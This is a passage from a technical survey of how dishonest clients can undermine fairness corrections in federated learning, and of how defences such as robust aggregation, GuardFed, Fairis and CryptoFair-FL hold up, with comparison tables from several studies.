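In ordinary federated averaging, a client can influence the shared model only through its update and the number of records it claims to have. Fairness methods also use group counts, gaps and fairness scores that clients report. The server uses these to decide how strongly to correct the model or how much weight to give each client, but it cannot check them because it never sees the records.

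One client's false report can stop the fairness correction for every client, and secure aggregation would hide the report. In the first lending example, bank 2 contributes −0.16 to the global gap of 0.32. If it claimed to approve 500 women instead of 180, its contribution would be −0.48 and the gap would appear to be zero, so FedGFT would stop correcting the model at both banks.

A client can also report its numbers honestly but send a harmful update. Enforcing fairness usually lowers accuracy somewhat, so an update that undoes it may leave accuracy unchanged or even raise it. A server that checks only accuracy would accept such an update. Gao, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *PFATTACK*, point out that a client might do this just to get a more accurate model. In Chang and Shokri's study of bias spreading between states, by contrast, every client was honest.

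### How far the gap widens

In *Fairness-Constrained Optimization Attack in Federated Learning*, Kasyap, Fang and colleagues (2025) randomly divided the Adult census records among ten clients. One or two clients tried to widen the demographic parity gap while still predicting income well. The table gives averages over ten runs, with gaps in percentage points. The median, trimmed mean and Krum are standard defences that discount updates unlike the rest. FairTrade trains each client under a fairness constraint and searches for a balance between fairness and accuracy.

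| Method | Gap, all honest | Gap, one dishonest | Gap, two dishonest | Accuracy, all honest (%) | Accuracy, two dishonest (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FedAvg | 37.1 | 44.3 | 49.8 | 70.8 | 71.3 |
| Median | 38.7 | 40.8 | 42.5 | 72.4 | 72.1 |
| Trimmed mean | 37.5 | 41.4 | 43.2 | 71.7 | 71.7 |
| Krum | 26.7 | 38.3 | 38.9 | 67.0 | 71.7 |
| FairFed | 36.8 | 44.2 | 49.8 | 70.8 | 71.4 |
| FairTrade | 2.0 | 4.9 | 8.4 | 70.8 | 69.7 |

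With federated averaging, one dishonest client widened the gap by 7 points and two widened it by 13, and accuracy did not fall. FairFed gave no protection, but it had barely reduced the gap even when all clients were honest. In FairTrade, debiasing at the honest clients limited the damage but did not prevent it. Its gap quadrupled with two dishonest clients, but was still less than a quarter of the gap that federated averaging had with no dishonest clients.

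The starting model was unusually poor. Its gap was about twice that of most ordinary models trained on Adult, and its accuracy was below the 75% or so that a model would get by predicting low income for everyone. The effect was smaller on some other data, such as records of a bank's marketing calls, where one dishonest client widened the gap under federated averaging by only 0.9 points. The paper's headline figure, an increase of up to 90%, refers to a rise from 0.1 to 1.0 points, because Kasyap and colleagues divide the increase by the gap after the attack.

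With the data split by an attribute instead of at random, two dishonest clients raised the gap under federated averaging from 31 to 99 points. But accuracy fell from 72% to 50%, so a server would easily detect a problem.

Gao and colleagues tested systems in which every honest client debiased its training and the server also adjusted the clients' weights for fairness. They split 2022 census records by state among 51 clients and used race as the protected attribute. A single dishonest client widened the demographic parity gap in all four systems, for both income and health insurance predictions, without reducing accuracy. Ten dishonest clients did about as much harm as one. The trimmed mean, a trimmed median and Krum did not stop the attack, which changed the model's parameters only slightly. The paper shows these results in charts without exact figures, so the effects are hard to compare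 in size with the Adult results.

In this test, the dishonest client's update could count for more than its normal share, which is possible when the server does not limit the size of updates. The client acted only near the end of training, and Gao and colleagues say the effect may not last if honest clients continue to train.

Neither team tested adversarial debiasing. A shared adversary learns from clients' updates and group labels, which the server cannot check either.

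### When a defence discounts honest clients

Standard defences rely on honest updates being similar to each other. Suppose five hospitals propose changing one of the model's weights by 0.1, 0.1, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.9, and the last hospital treats mostly minority patients. The average change is 0.3. The median is 0.2, and it would still be 0.2 if the last hospital had proposed 0.2 or 9. A trimmed mean that drops the highest and lowest values gives 0.17. The median and trimmed mean limit the harm a dishonest hospital can do, but they also reduce the influence of an honest hospital whose patients differ from those of the others.

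Malkani (2026) reports in *Who Pays for Byzantine Robustness?* that Touat and Bouchenak observed unfairness between demographic groups under outlier-resistant rules on tabular data. ("Byzantine" clients are those that may behave arbitrarily.) Malkani tested eight ways of combining updates, using medical data divided along real boundaries. On heart disease records from four hospitals, the outlier-resistant rules that ignored hospital size gave the smallest hospital, with 30 patients for training, only 49% to 66% of an equal share of influence.

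Large clients sometimes lost influence instead of small ones. On skin images from six centres, the median gave the largest centre about half an equal share of influence and the smallest more than one and a half times an equal share. Influence depended on how much a centre's updates differed from the others. Malkani measured influence and accuracy by hospital, so a minority group would lose out only if its patients were concentrated at hospitals with unusual updates.

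The median also made one subtle attack on the heart model more harmful. The attack lowered accuracy at the worst-served honest hospital by 9.5 points under the median, but left it almost unchanged under equally weighted averaging. On the skin images, weighting the median by number of records let one centre determine the shared model alone, because it held 53% of the images. Some rules cannot be used in small federations. Krum requires at least five clients to tolerate one dishonest client, and a related rule, Bulyan, requires seven.

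With all hospitals honest, centred clipping, which clips large updates instead of discarding them, was within 0.2 points of equally weighted averaging on two datasets and 2.5 points better on the heart data. However, Malkani's attacks were not designed to widen gaps between demographic groups.

A defence can widen such a gap even when every client is honest. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025) tested FLTrust in *GuardFed*. FLTrust compares each client's update with one that the server trains on its own clean data. On an even split of the Adult dataset, the equal opportunity gap was 1.8 points with federated averaging and 27.4 with FLTrust, although both used reweighting to improve fairness. With the median, another defence, the gap was only 2.8 points, so the problem depends on the defence and the data.

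### GuardFed: a trusted dataset at the server

GuardFed also relies on clean data at the server, but uses it to check fairness as well. The server holds 1% of the training records and generates synthetic records equal to another 4%. In each round it trains its own debiased update on these data and gives every client a trust score:

trust = max(0, similarity) × exp(−τ × gap)

Similarity is the cosine between the client's update and the server's, which is 1 if they point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. The gap is the equal opportunity gap of the client's model on the server's data, and τ sets how much the gap lowers the score. With a similarity of 0.8 and τ = 5, a client with a gap of 2 points scores 0.72 and one with a gap of 30 points scores 0.18. The server averages only the updates that score above a threshold.

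The server measures the gap itself, so a client cannot pass the check by reporting a false number. Li and colleagues tested this with 20 clients per round, 20% of them dishonest. In one attack, the dishonest clients trained on false group labels. In another, some did this while others tried to lower accuracy. The table shows results for an uneven split of COMPAS, with accuracy in per cent and the equal opportunity gap in points. FairGuard is an earlier defence against false group labels.

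| Method | Accuracy, all honest | Gap, all honest | Accuracy, false labels | Gap, false labels | Accuracy, combined attack | Gap, combined attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FedAvg | 65.5 | 15.2 | 64.9 | 40.9 | 54.6 | 3.4 |
| FairFed | 66.3 | 6.6 | 61.7 | 33.0 | 53.5 | 7.6 |
| Median | 65.7 | 19.4 | 65.4 | 13.9 | 65.3 | 25.8 |
| FLTrust | 64.6 | 20.0 | 63.6 | 19.6 | 63.2 | 21.7 |
| FairGuard | 65.5 | 14.4 | 65.3 | 11.6 | 54.3 | 4.0 |
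| GuardFed | 66.1 | 4.7 | 65.2 | 0.4 | 65.8 | 5.5 |

Although every method included reweighting, false labels raised the gap under federated averaging (FedAvg) from 15 to 41 points. The small gaps for FedAvg, FairFed and FairGuard under the combined attack mean little because those models were only slightly better than guessing. Only GuardFed stayed accurate and kept a small gap. It still worked when half of the clients were dishonest, so it does not depend on an honest majority.

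The exact figures are less reliable. COMPAS is so small that chance could explain the difference between gaps of 4.7 and 0.4 points. In the uneven splits of both COMPAS and Adult, GuardFed also has exactly the same two fairness gaps under the combined attack as under an attack on accuracy alone, which is unlikely for separate training runs. On Adult, GuardFed's demographic parity gap stayed between 6 and 10 points, little better than federated averaging with honest clients.

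GuardFed's main drawback is that someone must collect trustworthy records with correct group labels, even though federated learning is meant to avoid pooling data. One per cent of the Adult training records includes only about ten high-earning women, and synthetic records based on them add no new information about such women. The server must also inspect each client's model, which rules out secure aggregation. Setting τ to 50 made the model fail completely under the combined attack.

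GuardFed could also exclude an honest client whose patients or customers differ from those in the server's data. The tests provide little evidence about this risk, because the split that Li and colleagues call highly uneven used a Dirichlet parameter of 5, which produces a much more even split than the 0.1 in FairFed's hardest test.

### Fairis: a bound on one client's influence

Trivedi, Kaaniche and colleagues (2026), in *Fairis*, do not require any data at the server. Each client reports its local equal opportunity gap Fₖ, as a number between 0 and 1, and receives the weight

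ωₖ = (η − Fₖ) / Σⱼ (η − Fⱼ)

where η is slightly above 1. With η = 1.01 and gaps of 0.2, 0.2 and 0.8, the third client's weight is 11% instead of a third. No weight ever reaches zero, so an honest client with a wide gap keeps some influence.

The server also clips every update to a maximum length C, because a client with a small weight could otherwise still move the model far by sending an enormous update. With clipping, client k can move the model by at most ωₖC in one round, and this bound shrinks as the client's reported gap grows. One of the paper's authors checked the proofs with Lean, a proof assistant.

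Trivedi and colleagues tested Fairis with three clients, one of them dishonest. On credit records from Taiwan, a mild attack lowered the dishonest client's own accuracy by only about half a point, so an accuracy check would probably have missed it. Fairis reduced that client's weight from 33% to 20%. On Adult, it gave the dishonest client slightly more than a third of the weight under all but the strongest attack, because the honest clients had wide gaps too. Under the strongest attack, the dishonest client's weight fell to 18%, but its accuracy also fell by 20 points, which an accuracy check would catch.

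Reducing the dishonest client's influence did not reliably make the honest clients' models fairer. Under the strongest attack, their average fairness gap on German credit data was 36 points with Fairis and 39 with federated averaging, and Fairis brought no improvement on Adult. Trivedi and colleagues did not test FairTrade, which had resisted Kasyap's attack best, and they call that test the most important experiment missing from their paper.

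The guarantee assumes that fewer than half of clients are dishonest and that all clients, including dishonest ones, report their gaps truthfully. The second assumption is hard to justify, since a client willing to send a harmful model also has an incentive to report a small gap. Fairis also relies on local gaps, so it would give both banks in the first lending example equal weight and miss the global gap of 32 points. Honest clients can also lose influence. A client with few minority records may measure a wide gap by chance, and in the tests clipping shortened 9% to 31% of honest updates.

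### What cryptographic checks can prove

Verifiable fairness protocols try to avoid having to trust clients' reports. In CryptoFair-FL, the system in *Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning with Verifiable Fairness Guarantees*, each client counts its positive and negative predictions for each of two groups, adds noise to the counts and encrypts them. The server adds up the counts without decrypting them, and several clients must cooperate to decrypt the totals. Each client also supplies a range proof, which shows, without revealing the count, that it lies between zero and the client's number of records.

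A range proof rejects impossible counts, but it cannot detect a false count within the allowed range. Bank 2 has 1,000 applicants, so it could claim to have approved 500 women when it approved 180, and the claim would pass. The protocol can therefore verify that the server added up the reports correctly, but not that the reports were true. It also assumes a partly trusted coordinator and an honest majority. The experiments measured how well attackers could infer private information, but did not include clients that lied about their counts.

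The checks are practical for a group of institutions. One check took 13 seconds with 10 clients and about three minutes with 100, compared with 25 hours for a simpler encrypted method. With 50 clients, each training round required 2.3 times as much communication as federated averaging.

A stronger protocol would make each client prove that it calculated its gap correctly from its own data. Trivedi and colleagues are working on such a proof for Fairis, and on an alternative that rechecks a sample of the reported scores. A proof of correct calculation would stop a client from making up a score, but it would not show that the records were real or that their group labels were correct.
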